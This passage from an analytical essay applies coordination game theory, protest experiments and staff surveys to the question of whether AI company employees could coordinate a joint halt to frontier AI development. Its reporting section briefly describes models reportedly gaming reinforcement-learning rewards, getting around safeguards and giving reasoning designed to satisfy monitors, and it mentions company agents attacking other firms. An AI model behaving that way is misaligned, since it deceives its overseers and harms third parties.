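To find that value, consider someone whose estimate is exactly at the meeting point. Colleagues with lower estimates will join and colleagues with higher ones won't. But this person can't tell whether their own estimate is unusually high or unusually low, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the estimates. It is as likely that 10% of colleagues will join as that 50% or 90% will. The chance that the share reaches k is therefore 1 − k, and joining is worthwhile when 1 − k is above c / (b + c), which means

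k < b / (b + c).

If b is twice c, people join only if the stop needs less than two thirds of them. If b equals c, they join only if it needs less than half. For people to join a stop that needs 90% of them, b must be more than nine times c.

Surprisingly, this result requires only slight uncertainty about k. Even if each employee knows k to within one percentage point, a person at the meeting point still behaves like someone who knows nothing about how many will join.

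A similar rule applies to small groups, but it uses the number of participants instead of their share. If all five companies have to stop, a company at the meeting point puts the chance that the other four will all stop at one in five, so b must be at least four times c. If four of the five are enough, the chance that enough others stop rises to two in five, and b only has to be one and a half times c. If a thousand employees must all join, b has to be 999 times c.

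With the payoffs from the earlier model and |D| = 9W, a company with this belief should expect to do better by stopping only if the doom probability is above about 28% when there are five companies, compared with 18% when there are two. The companies have little room to relax the requirement that all of them stop, because one developer that keeps building may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Employees have much more room, since a company might be unable to train its next model if half of its researchers refused to work on it.

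A public signal undermines the argument about ranks. Suppose a widely read survey says that a stop needs half of the staff, and someone's own estimate is 65%. That person can guess that most colleagues, who read the same survey, have lower estimates, so their own estimate is no longer equally likely to hold any rank. If public information is precise enough compared with private estimates, both equilibria are possible again. The outcome could then depend on whether people expect the stop to succeed, so a stop that needs 80% of the staff could succeed and one that needs 40% could fail.

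Such signals can also come from people's behaviour. In slides from *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* that address criticisms of the theory, Morris and Shin (2007) note that market prices can serve as a coordination device in this way, and ask what the "noisy" private signals would be in real life. Among AI researchers, a running count of colleagues who say they would stop might play the same role as market prices. A high count could persuade a hesitant majority to join, while a count that stalls at 4% after a week could discourage them from doing so.

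### Gaining from a stop without joining it

The rule for k assumes that b is positive, which is far from obvious. If a stop succeeds, everyone is safer, including the people who ignored it, so the added safety is no reason to have joined. An employee who joins gains a clear conscience and perhaps the good opinion of colleagues, but loses pay and shares, and possibly a career. If the losses outweigh the gains, b is negative, and an employee who is certain that the stop will succeed does better by staying at work.

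Companies differ from individual engineers because a company that keeps building could itself cause the catastrophe. In the two-developer model, b is q|D| − (1 − q)W, which is positive exactly when q is above q*. One engineer among thousands who keeps working hardly changes q, so fear of catastrophe gives that engineer much less reason to join the stop than it gives the company.

The exception is a person whose participation decides whether the stop succeeds. If a stop needs every employee, each of them is in this position and nobody can free-ride, but one refusal makes it fail. A stop that needs only half the employees can survive many refusals, which makes it easier for each person to leave it to the others.

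A field experiment in Hong Kong suggests that this is a real problem. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) followed 1,234 university students around the pro-democracy march of July 1, 2016. A week before the march, the researchers asked the students whether they planned to take part and paid them for correctly guessing what percentage of the others planned to. The correct answer was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a random two thirds of the students. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had taken part.

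Students who had guessed too low raised their estimate of their classmates' turnout by about 4.5 percentage points and became 2.1 points less likely to march. Those who had guessed too high lowered their estimate by about 9.5 points and became 6.4 points more likely to march. Both effects are the opposite of what a stag hunt would produce.

The effects are estimated from only 37 marchers, 3% of the students. Among those who had guessed too high, the reported rates imply that 18 of the 248 students who heard the true figure marched, compared with one of the 113 who didn't hear it. The fall among those who had guessed too low is only weakly significant. Attendance was self-reported, although a separate test suggested that the students answered honestly about peaceful opposition to the government.

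Cantoni and colleagues find some support for three explanations. Students may have treated a large march as a public good that others could supply. They also thought that a bigger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. Finally, attending a small march is stronger evidence of a person's convictions, and those who went after learning that it would be small had more radical friends than the other marchers.

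The first explanation applies directly to AI staff. Telling researchers that more of their colleagues would stop than they thought could persuade some to keep working. The second may not apply, since a company can dismiss ten people much more easily than a thousand. Hong Kong's marches also took place every year, so anyone could skip one. Cantoni and colleagues think that people may behave more as in a stag hunt when a single protest will either bring down a dictator or end in the movement's defeat, and a one-time walkout at an AI company is closer to that. The experiment is less informative about a handful of companies, because a company that knows its own participation is essential can't leave the stop to the others.

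A follow-up experiment, *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2019), used payments to draw randomly chosen students indirectly into a protest. Those students were more likely to attend another protest a year later, although their political beliefs hadn't changed. This gives some reason to start early, because people who have taken part in a small collective action may be easier to bring into the next one, whatever they think of its chances.

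### What groups do in the laboratory

Experimenters can build games in which b is certainly positive and then test whether people trust one another enough. The harshest of these is the *minimum-effort game*. Each player chooses a level of effort, and everyone's pay depends on the lowest level chosen, much as the slowest worker sets the speed of an assembly line. Effort above the minimum is wasted. All players do best when everyone chooses the highest level, but everyone choosing the highest and everyone choosing the lowest are both equilibria.

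*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiments. Pairs of players reached the best equilibrium, but groups of 14 to 16 never did better than the cautious choice that protects a player against the worst the others could do.

Group size matters because it affects how confident a player can be that all the others will choose the top level. Equilibrium alone doesn't explain the effect, since everyone choosing the top level is an equilibrium for two players and for sixteen. If a player is 90% sure of each of the others, the chance that all of them choose the top level is 90% in a pair but 23% in a group of 15, where there are 14 others. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) likewise traces the pattern to *strategic uncertainty*,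 meaning doubt about what other players will do, and explains it by how players adapt over repeated rounds.

A joint stop by all frontier developers is a minimum-effort game if a single holdout can ruin it. Five companies fall between the group sizes that succeeded and those that failed, and the results don't show at what size cooperation starts to fail. They suggest that each extra company whose consent is essential makes a stop harder, even if that company is as willing as the rest. A stop that required every one of thousands of employees to take part looks hopeless.

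Groups do better when they can succeed even if some members refuse. The working paper *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001) tested this with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who played in groups of 15. In each decision, a student chose between a safe payment of 20 or 50 points and a risky option. The risky option paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise, and the higher Y was, the fewer people it needed. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in the others each student saw a private figure that could be up to 10 points above or below it.

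The groups quickly settled on a cutoff and took the risk together whenever Y was above it. In the most common version with the safe payment of 20, the cutoff averaged about 40 points when Y was public. At that value, the risky option succeeded only if at least 10 of the 15 players chose it. A player with the uniform belief from the theory of global games would have taken the risk only if nine or fewer were needed, so the students trusted each other slightly more than the theory predicts.

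But the trust had a limit, and Heinemann and colleagues never saw a group settle on a cutoff that required more than 12 of the 15 to join. When the safe payment was 50, the average cutoff was about 53. At that cutoff, the risky option needed only seven people, and students risked 50 points to gain about three. The number of people needed seems to have mattered more to them than the size of the prize. This is encouraging for a staff walkout that can succeed with half of the researchers, but discouraging for a pact that needs every company.

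Making Y public lowered the cutoff by only 2.45 points on a scale from 10 to 90, so groups took the joint risk slightly more often. The published version of the study, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), also reports only small differences in behaviour between public and private information.

That seems to clash with the baker and butcher experiments, where a loudspeaker announcement raised cooperation from about half to nearly 90%, because participants in the two kinds of experiment lacked different information. The baker could be unsure whether the butcher knew that the baker knew the price. Heinemann's students all knew the rules and roughly what everyone else had seen. They also made 160 decisions each and learned after every round how many had taken the risk, so by the end they had a good sense of their group's habits, whether or not they had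 all seen the same number.

AI companies won't get 16 rounds of practice at stopping, but the minimum-effort experiments suggest that practice on something easier could help. According to Heinemann and colleagues, large groups in this line of research reached the best equilibrium after first coordinating well in another version of the game. Companies that had already worked together to delay a release or halt one narrow kind of experiment would have seen one another comply before they had to risk a longer stop.

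The students' choices also give a rough idea of how much they trusted each other. With public information, their cutoffs fit well with a belief that each of the other players would take the risk with a probability of about two thirds, though Heinemann and colleagues note that they arrived at this figure only after seeing the data. If researchers at an AI company had similar confidence in their colleagues, they would be almost certain that a stop would succeed if it needed half of a large staff to join, and fail if it needed 80%.

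## Do AI researchers know what their colleagues would do?

A researcher willing to join a stop if half the staff joined has to guess whether that many would. Researchers see their colleagues training models all day but hear only some of what those colleagues think about the work, so a reluctant staff can look much like an eager one.

Psychologists call one mistake of this kind *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. It often happens in lectures. The lecturer asks for questions, and a student who is lost keeps quiet out of embarrassment. Nobody else speaks either, so the student concludes that everyone else understood, although they may be just as lost and embarrassed.

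In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described a behaviour that often keeps such mistakes going. People misrepresent what they want because of the social pressure they think they are under, which he called *preference falsification*. An engineer who fears a new model but cheers at its launch party is doing this, and colleagues who see the cheering become a little surer that nobody else is afraid. Kuran used the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In a poll a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

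People can also overestimate how many others share their views. A safety researcher who supports a joint stop and has lunch every day with other safety researchers could easily overestimate how many people at AI companies privately agree.

### One threshold in a hundred

Even someone who knew everybody's private views might be unable to predict what they would do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must join before that person does. Granovetter's example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to a walkout at an AI company.

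Suppose 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with threshold 0 walks out alone. The one with threshold 1 sees this and follows. Two people have now left, so the one with threshold 2 follows too, and so on until all 100 have left.

If the threshold of 1 rises to 2 and the others stay the same, the first researcher still walks out. No one follows, because everyone left inside needs to see at least two people outside.

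The average threshold is 49.5 in the first company and 49.51 in the second, so the two would look almost the same in a survey of opinion. One extra volunteer would have been enough to empty the second company's building, because with two people outside, both researchers with threshold 2 would leave, and the rest would follow.

In Granovetter's model, people join one after another and can see who has already joined, so somebody has to go first. Thresholds also depend on what people are joining. A researcher who would sign a letter after ten colleagues had signed might need to see five hundred walk out before giving up a salary.

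### Correcting a false belief

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether correcting pluralistic ignorance changes what people do. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), they studied 500 young married men in Riyadh, where husbands usually make the final decision about whether their wives work. The men attended sessions in groups of about 30, mostly from the same neighbourhood. Privately, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63% of the others in the room would agree.

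The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who hadn't. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of the men who had heard it had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The researchers found no clear difference in how many wives were working outside the home.

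In the Hong Kong experiment, by contrast, students who learned that more of their classmates planned to march became less likely to go. This may be because a student could stay at home and still benefit if the march succeeded, whereas a Saudi family gains from the wife's job however many other wives work, and the husband's worry was what people would think.

An AI researcher who says publicly "I would stop if the others did" may mainly risk disapproval, which matters less once it's clear that many people agree. Whoever stops loses money, while everyone shares the added safety. Correcting researchers' beliefs about their colleagues may therefore change their public statements long before it leads any of them to stop.

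### What AI researchers want

The best-known figures on researchers' own views come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest in a series of surveys that Grace has led since 2016. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results.

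The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%. A year earlier the median was 5%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

Researchers were much less united about what to do. AI Impacts asked what global rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Faster and slower progress each got 34%, and the current rate got 29%. The share choosing much slower progress rose from 5% to 9% in a year. The previous round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also showed researchers divided over the pace.

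Because this question was about the global rate, a researcher who answered "slower" wanted everybody to slow down, not just one company. That answer is close to step 4 of the argument for continuing, the claim that many would stop if the others did. But about a third of researchers chose "slower", and wanting to slow down is not the same as being willing to stop.

The answers were almost two years old by the autumn of 2026. They are also weak evidence about the views of the people who would have to cooperate in a joint stop, because frontier developers now publish less at these venues, and AI Impacts thinks their staff are probably underrepresented.

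Frontier AI researchers may have different views from academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the frontier researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth.

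In a newer and much smaller survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. Almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. If the survey is the same, a little over a tenth, only about a dozen people, wanted to stop. Cybernews and AI Impacts asked different questions of different groups, so the two results don't show that opinion has shifted.

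How researchers answer also depends on whether the question mentions catastrophe. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of answers to an open question, sorted by hand. Most of the worries were about more immediate social problems. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, probably the same one, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still spend more time worrying about something else, but may then be unwilling to give up much for a joint stop.

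### What they think the others believe

To find pluralistic ignorance, a survey has to ask people both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael et al., 2022) asked natural language processing researchers both questions. Only 17% of respondents agreed that bigger versions of existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree.

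Probably few of them were hiding their opinions. The minority who believed in bigger models were producing famous results, so people may have mistaken the most visible view for the most common one. A similar mistake could happen inside a frontier developer, where the people who most want to go faster are often the ones announcing new models.

Michael and colleagues carried out the survey before ChatGPT was released, and the field has changed a lot since. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey asking staff at the frontier developers whether they would stop if the other companies did, and how many of their colleagues they think would say yes. Without one, we don't know whether those staff underestimate, overestimate or correctly judge each other's willingness to stop.

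### Letters between companies

Staff have instead used public letters to show each other where they stand. In 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explains on the statement's page that it kept the text short to help people who can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

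Employees of Google and OpenAI later wrote a letter about military uses of AI that came even closer to the theory of common knowledge. Anthropic had rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept it. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the employees accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

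Staff from more companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, 2026 and reprinted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this isn't guaranteed. They say that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They write that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But they say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for doing so.

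They don't ask anyone to slow down now or propose a speed limit, date or condition for a stop, and they promise nothing themselves. Some reporters missed this. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said the staff had urged the government to slow development.

Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether it is time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called the text "softpedaling". He compared the situation to engineers disagreeing over whether a bridge has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse. Officials would close the bridge immediately, he argued, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

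### Who signed

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list from the day of publication has 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, with a few from smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz found SpaceXAI conspicuously absent.

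Later that day, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Both the staff totals and the signatures include people in sales and recruitment. The share among researchers could be much higher. For example, if a quarter of Anthropic's staff were researchers and every signatory were a researcher, 39% of its researchers would have signed. The share at DeepMind may be lower than the table shows, since some Google signatories work in other parts of the company.

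People who share the letter's concerns may not have signed it because they didn't see it in time or wanted a stronger one. But a worried employee who hears that 4% of staff signed could easily conclude that the other 96% are happy with the current pace, and end up with a less accurate idea of their colleagues' views than before.

The count was 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote the next day. According to Willison, it reached 1,324 by August 2, and it later rose to 1,386. The total grew by about 22% after publication, which is less than the rush we would expect if many employees had been waiting to see a thousand names before adding their own. Perhaps most of those who were willing had already heard about the letter and signed. The rest may also have had reasons for not signing that were unrelated to the number of signatures.

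### What the letter made common knowledge

Anyone at a frontier developer could read the list and know that colleagues and rivals could read it too. This made it common knowledge, or close to it, that more than a thousand people at competing companies, including some of the most senior, wanted a way to slow down together. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter, making public their official support for building tools for doing so.

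The letter changed some outsiders' views. Mowshowitz took the number of signatures as evidence that support was stronger than he had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, became more optimistic about the future, largely because of the letter.

But the letter left open whether any developer would stop if the others did, what work it would stop, and whether it would keep its word.

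The signatories' comments show that people with quite different views signed. Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping." Her colleague Micah Carroll thought that people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Jacob Coxon, listed as an Anthropic employee, accused Anthropic and OpenAI six weeks later of gambling with people's lives. Someone reading only the list couldn't have distinguished him from a signatory who merely wanted the government to have a contingency plan.

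Signing may also have been easy for many of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Signing something the boss supports is weaker evidence of conviction than signing something the boss opposes. Still, almost a quarter of the original signatories withheld their names, so even this mild request seemed risky to some of them.

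### Reports from inside

Stronger views have mostly reached the public through anonymous sources. In August, one source told Axios there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

On November 24, Axios published a more alarming report, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many employees doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to halt training.

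They had two main worries. The first was that advanced models can learn to cheat on the tests that earn them rewards in reinforcement learning, and to get around safeguards. The second was that the most capable models increasingly hide their reasoning, sometimes by giving explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that one researcher told Axios that models smarter than their makers would be able to trick them.

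The report is evidence that some insiders want much more than the letter asked for, but it doesn't show how many. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 employees between them in July, so two dozen sources are fewer than one in 500, and journalists don't choose their sources at random. Daily Sabah and IBTimes UK also don't say whether the people who wanted to halt training would do so at their own company alone or, as in step 4, only if its rivals did the same.

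Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow or hold back releases even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither company committed in its reply to halting training.

### Why staff keep quiet

Some employees have been afraid of breaking a contract. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. According to The Hill, six of them stayed anonymous. The group wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted protection from retaliation, the South China Morning Post reported.

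Employees with valuable shares also have a financial reason not to antagonise the company, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October must have made others more careful.

Others may keep quiet to protect their influence. Someone who hopes to improve a company's safety decisions from within may worry that calling for a stop will get them excluded from the meetings where it makes them. Staying quiet can be sensible for one person, but when many people do it, the company looks more united than it is. Politicians who see respected safety researchers still at work may also conclude that the researchers think the pace is acceptable.

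Some employees are silent because they don't want a stop. They may think the risk is small or that the benefits justify it. Nobody can tell from silence alone how many such employees there are.

### Would a few more voices matter?

Granovetter's example suggests that one more person speaking up can sometimes change the outcome, and the events of September 2026 look a little like that. Two days after Coxon's accusation, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

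*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several others. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, backed Coxon's concern and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Within days, company heads also called for a slower pace.

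But Coxon may not have caused all of this. Everyone involved had watched OpenAI's agents break into other companies that summer, and many might have spoken out anyway. Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted by IBTimes UK, thought attitudes among the people he knew at the labs had begun to shift in June. Hubinger and Williams had both signed the July letter, so their colleagues already knew they took the danger seriously.

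How much a statement changes minds depends partly on who makes it. Colleagues expect a safety researcher to worry about safety, so they learn little from hearing it. They would learn more if the head of a pretraining team, whose job is to build the next model, said publicly that they would stop work if their counterparts at other companies did. The statement would also give those counterparts information they need about what the team head would do, which an estimate of the chance of extinction doesn't provide.

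Insiders who speak publicly can reach lawmakers as well as colleagues. After the November report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. A congressional committee can't question an unnamed source, so it could still matter that these employees speak under their own names, even if their views would surprise nobody inside the companies.

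## Could a conditional pledge or a staff organisation bring about a joint stop?

An employee who speaks publicly about the danger of AI still doesn't know how many colleagues would stop work at the same time. A *conditional pledge*, which economists also call an *assurance contract*, addresses this problem with a promise to act that binds only once a stated number of others have made it. Crowdfunding sites work this way when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

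Staff could also form a lasting organisation, such as a union, that makes demands and calls strikes. People at AI companies discussed both ideas in 2026.

### How an assurance contract works

Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and a dike will hold it back only if enough people help build it. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses this example to distinguish two reasons for not helping. People may expect too few others to help, which would waste their own effort, or they may expect enough others to help, in which case the dike will protect everybody anyway.

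The table shows one townsperson's payoff under four arrangements. The first three use Tabarrok's numbers, and the bonus of 10 in the last is illustrative.

| Arrangement | Townsperson | If the others don't help | If the others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | helps | −100 | 900 |
| No contract | refuses | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people sign | signs | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people sign | refuses | 0 | 950 |
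| Work starts only if everyone signs | signs | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs | refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone must sign, with a bonus if it fails | signs | 10 | 900 |
| Everyone must sign, with a bonus if it fails | refuses | 0 | 0 |

Without a contract, each person does better by refusing to help build the dike, whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If work starts only once enough people have signed, nobody's effort is wasted, but a person still gains 50 by letting the others build. If everyone has to sign, that temptation disappears too, because the dike won't be built if anyone refuses.

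The third arrangement can still fail if people are pessimistic. If signing takes any effort, such as a walk to the town hall, people who expect somebody to refuse won't bother. Tabarrok's solution is the *dominant assurance contract*, which pays signers a bonus if too few people sign. The bonus gives people who expect failure a reason to sign, while those who expect success still sign to get the dike.

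Tabarrok (2017), in *Making Markets Work Better*, imagines ten people who would each get $100 of value from something that costs $800 in total. A sponsor asks each of them for $80 and promises $5 to each person who signed if anybody refuses. All ten do best to sign, so the sponsor never has to pay the $5. Tabarrok writes in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that such bonuses also worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas.

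Some people may not need a bonus. Tabarrok imagines townspeople who would never knowingly leave their share of the work to others, but who don't know that their neighbours feel the same way. Each would help if the others did, much like the AI researchers in step 4 of the argument for continuing. An ordinary assurance contract is enough for such people, because nobody has to act until enough others have promised to.

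It is much less use to people who consider only their own gains. Suppose a researcher values a successful stop at V and would lose S in pay and career prospects by taking part. Their signature changes the result only if the pledge is exactly one name short. Signing is therefore worthwhile when

(chance of being the deciding name) × V > (chance that the stop goes ahead) × S.

If a pledge needs ten of 20 researchers, and each of the others has an even chance of signing, V must be about four times S. If it needs 500 of 1,000, V must be about 21 times S, because one signature decides the result only 2.5% of the time. A researcher who counts everybody's survival in V may easily value a stop at 21 times their personal loss, but one who thinks only of their own safety may not. The post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* makes the related argument that Tabarrok's contract can't raise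 much money when the sponsor can't tell who values the project enough.

### Five hundred dollars to resign

An online forum user suggested offering AI engineers a dominant assurance contract with a deadline at the end of 2024. If at least 90% of the engineers at each of several named companies signed, they would all resign. If not, each signer would get $500.

A $500 bonus is about an hour's pay for an engineer who earns $1 million a year, and about three minutes' pay for a star who earns $20 million. The bonus only has to make up for signing a pledge that fails, not for resigning. But if the engineer earning $1 million would lose a year's pay when the employer found out, $500 makes up for only a 1 in 2,000 chance of that happening.

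A sponsor could offer larger bonuses to signers if the pledge fails. With 5,000 signers, bonuses of $500 would cost $2.5 million and bonuses of $100,000 would cost $500 million. But large bonuses would attract engineers who don't want a stop and are sure it won't happen, so the number of signatures would no longer show how many people were willing to leave. Tabarrok's contract discourages this by making signers pay $80 if they guess wrong and enough people sign, but an engineer who signed the pledge for the bonus could stay at work if it succeeded.

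The money might achieve more if it were paid to people who stopped work, as union strike funds are. With $500 million, a fund could pay 1,000 engineers their full salaries of $1 million a year for six months, which would remove most of the financial cost of taking part.

The 90% threshold may be an even bigger obstacle than the size of the bonus. In the experiments by Heinemann and colleagues, no group of 15 settled on taking a risk that needed more than 12 people. A sceptic on the forum argued that engineers at each company think a rival would build AI less responsibly, so they would feel irresponsible for leaving. The contract deals with this worry, because nobody resigns unless the rival's engineers do too. But the sceptic also thought that Meta attracts engineers who aren't concerned about safety. If that's true, a pledge that required 90% of Meta's engineers would never take effect.

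### The pledge proposed in May 2026

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026, proposes a milder pledge with no bonus and no requirement to resign. Signers would stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months once at least N employees at each frontier developer had signed. They could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety research. The suggested developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Alibaba and DeepSeek. The idea came partly from biologists' recent moratorium on work towards "mirror life".

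The first step would be to survey staff at these companies about which version of the pledge they would sign and what stops them from signing. The answers could provide the missing evidence about how many frontier researchers would take part in a joint stop. The proposal's author expects that a university or research institute would need to put the survey through an ethics review.

If enough people were willing, a secure website would collect pledges under real names. It would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect, but publish running totals under disguised company names, such as 27 at company A and 98 at company B. The author argues that even a failed pledge could strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to act on their own. But politicians could just as easily conclude from a low total that researchers aren't very worried.

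The website would have to confirm where signers work without alerting their employers. The obvious method is to send a message to a work address, but the author doubts that anyone can do this without risk. A law firm could check payslips instead, but it would then hold a list of people willing to walk out, which their employers would want to see. If the checks were weak, a company could ask loyal employees to sign, help the pledge reach its threshold, and keep working while its rivals' researchers walked out.

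Staff who walk out may lose their jobs. In *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a forum discussion from September 2026, one participant expects companies to sideline people who refuse capability work, because firing them would create martyrs. A company seems more likely to sideline one researcher than five hundred who leave a training run unfinished.

Foreign researchers on work visas risk their immigration status as well as their jobs. The proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, although some of these people are now citizens or permanent residents. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. If K were three months, the visa could run out before the stop ended.

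Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek could face trouble for signing, from their government as well as their employer. If the pledge requires their signatures, it may never take effect. If it doesn't require them, American researchers have to accept stopping while Chinese developers keep working. The website could let each signer choose which companies their pledge depends on, though it would then have to check many different conditions.

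A shorter stop would reduce this problem. One commenter estimated in May that the less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long stop would need xAI's staff to take part. By the same estimate, the leading developers could stop for two months without losing their lead, but two months is a short time to solve a safety problem or pass a law.

### Choosing the number

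A pledge that requires N people at every company to sign depends on the company whose staff are least willing. Only 62 people from Meta had signed the July letter by its first day, and signing it committed them to much less than a promise to stop work would. If 50 people at Meta would sign the pledge, organisers might set N at 50, but that is less than 0.5% of OpenAI's employees.

Tabarrok found that a sponsor who doesn't know how much each person values a project should set the threshold slightly above the expected number of signers. This gives each signer a good chance of being the one who decides whether the threshold is met. But a walkout also has to involve enough people to slow the company down.

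Suppose a company has 1,000 capability researchers, 150 of whom would stop work, and it would take 300 departures to halt the next training run. A pledge that takes effect at 150 signatures would remove the most worried staff without halting the run, and one that requires 300 would never take effect. No threshold works unless organisers persuade more people or ask different ones. For example, if only 60 people know how to manage the run and 40 of them are willing to stop, a pledge among those 60 might be enough.

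Pledges can help where an ordinary walkout would stall. In the version of Granovetter's example where one researcher leaves and 99 stay, each of the 99 would leave if everyone else did. If they each privately told a trusted organiser how many others would have to leave for them to join, the organiser could see that all 100 would leave together and call on them at once, so nobody would have to go first.

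### What a running total would do

A high early total would encourage hesitant colleagues to sign, and a low one would put them off, even if hundreds were waiting for someone else to sign first. The website could hide a low total by publishing no figure until 100 people had signed. After a month without an announcement, though, staff would guess few had signed.

Other problems appear as the total approaches N. If N is 500 and 480 people have signed, some of those who haven't may wait for others to fill the last 20 places. Some of the 480 may have signed only as a gesture and now face the prospect of months without pay.

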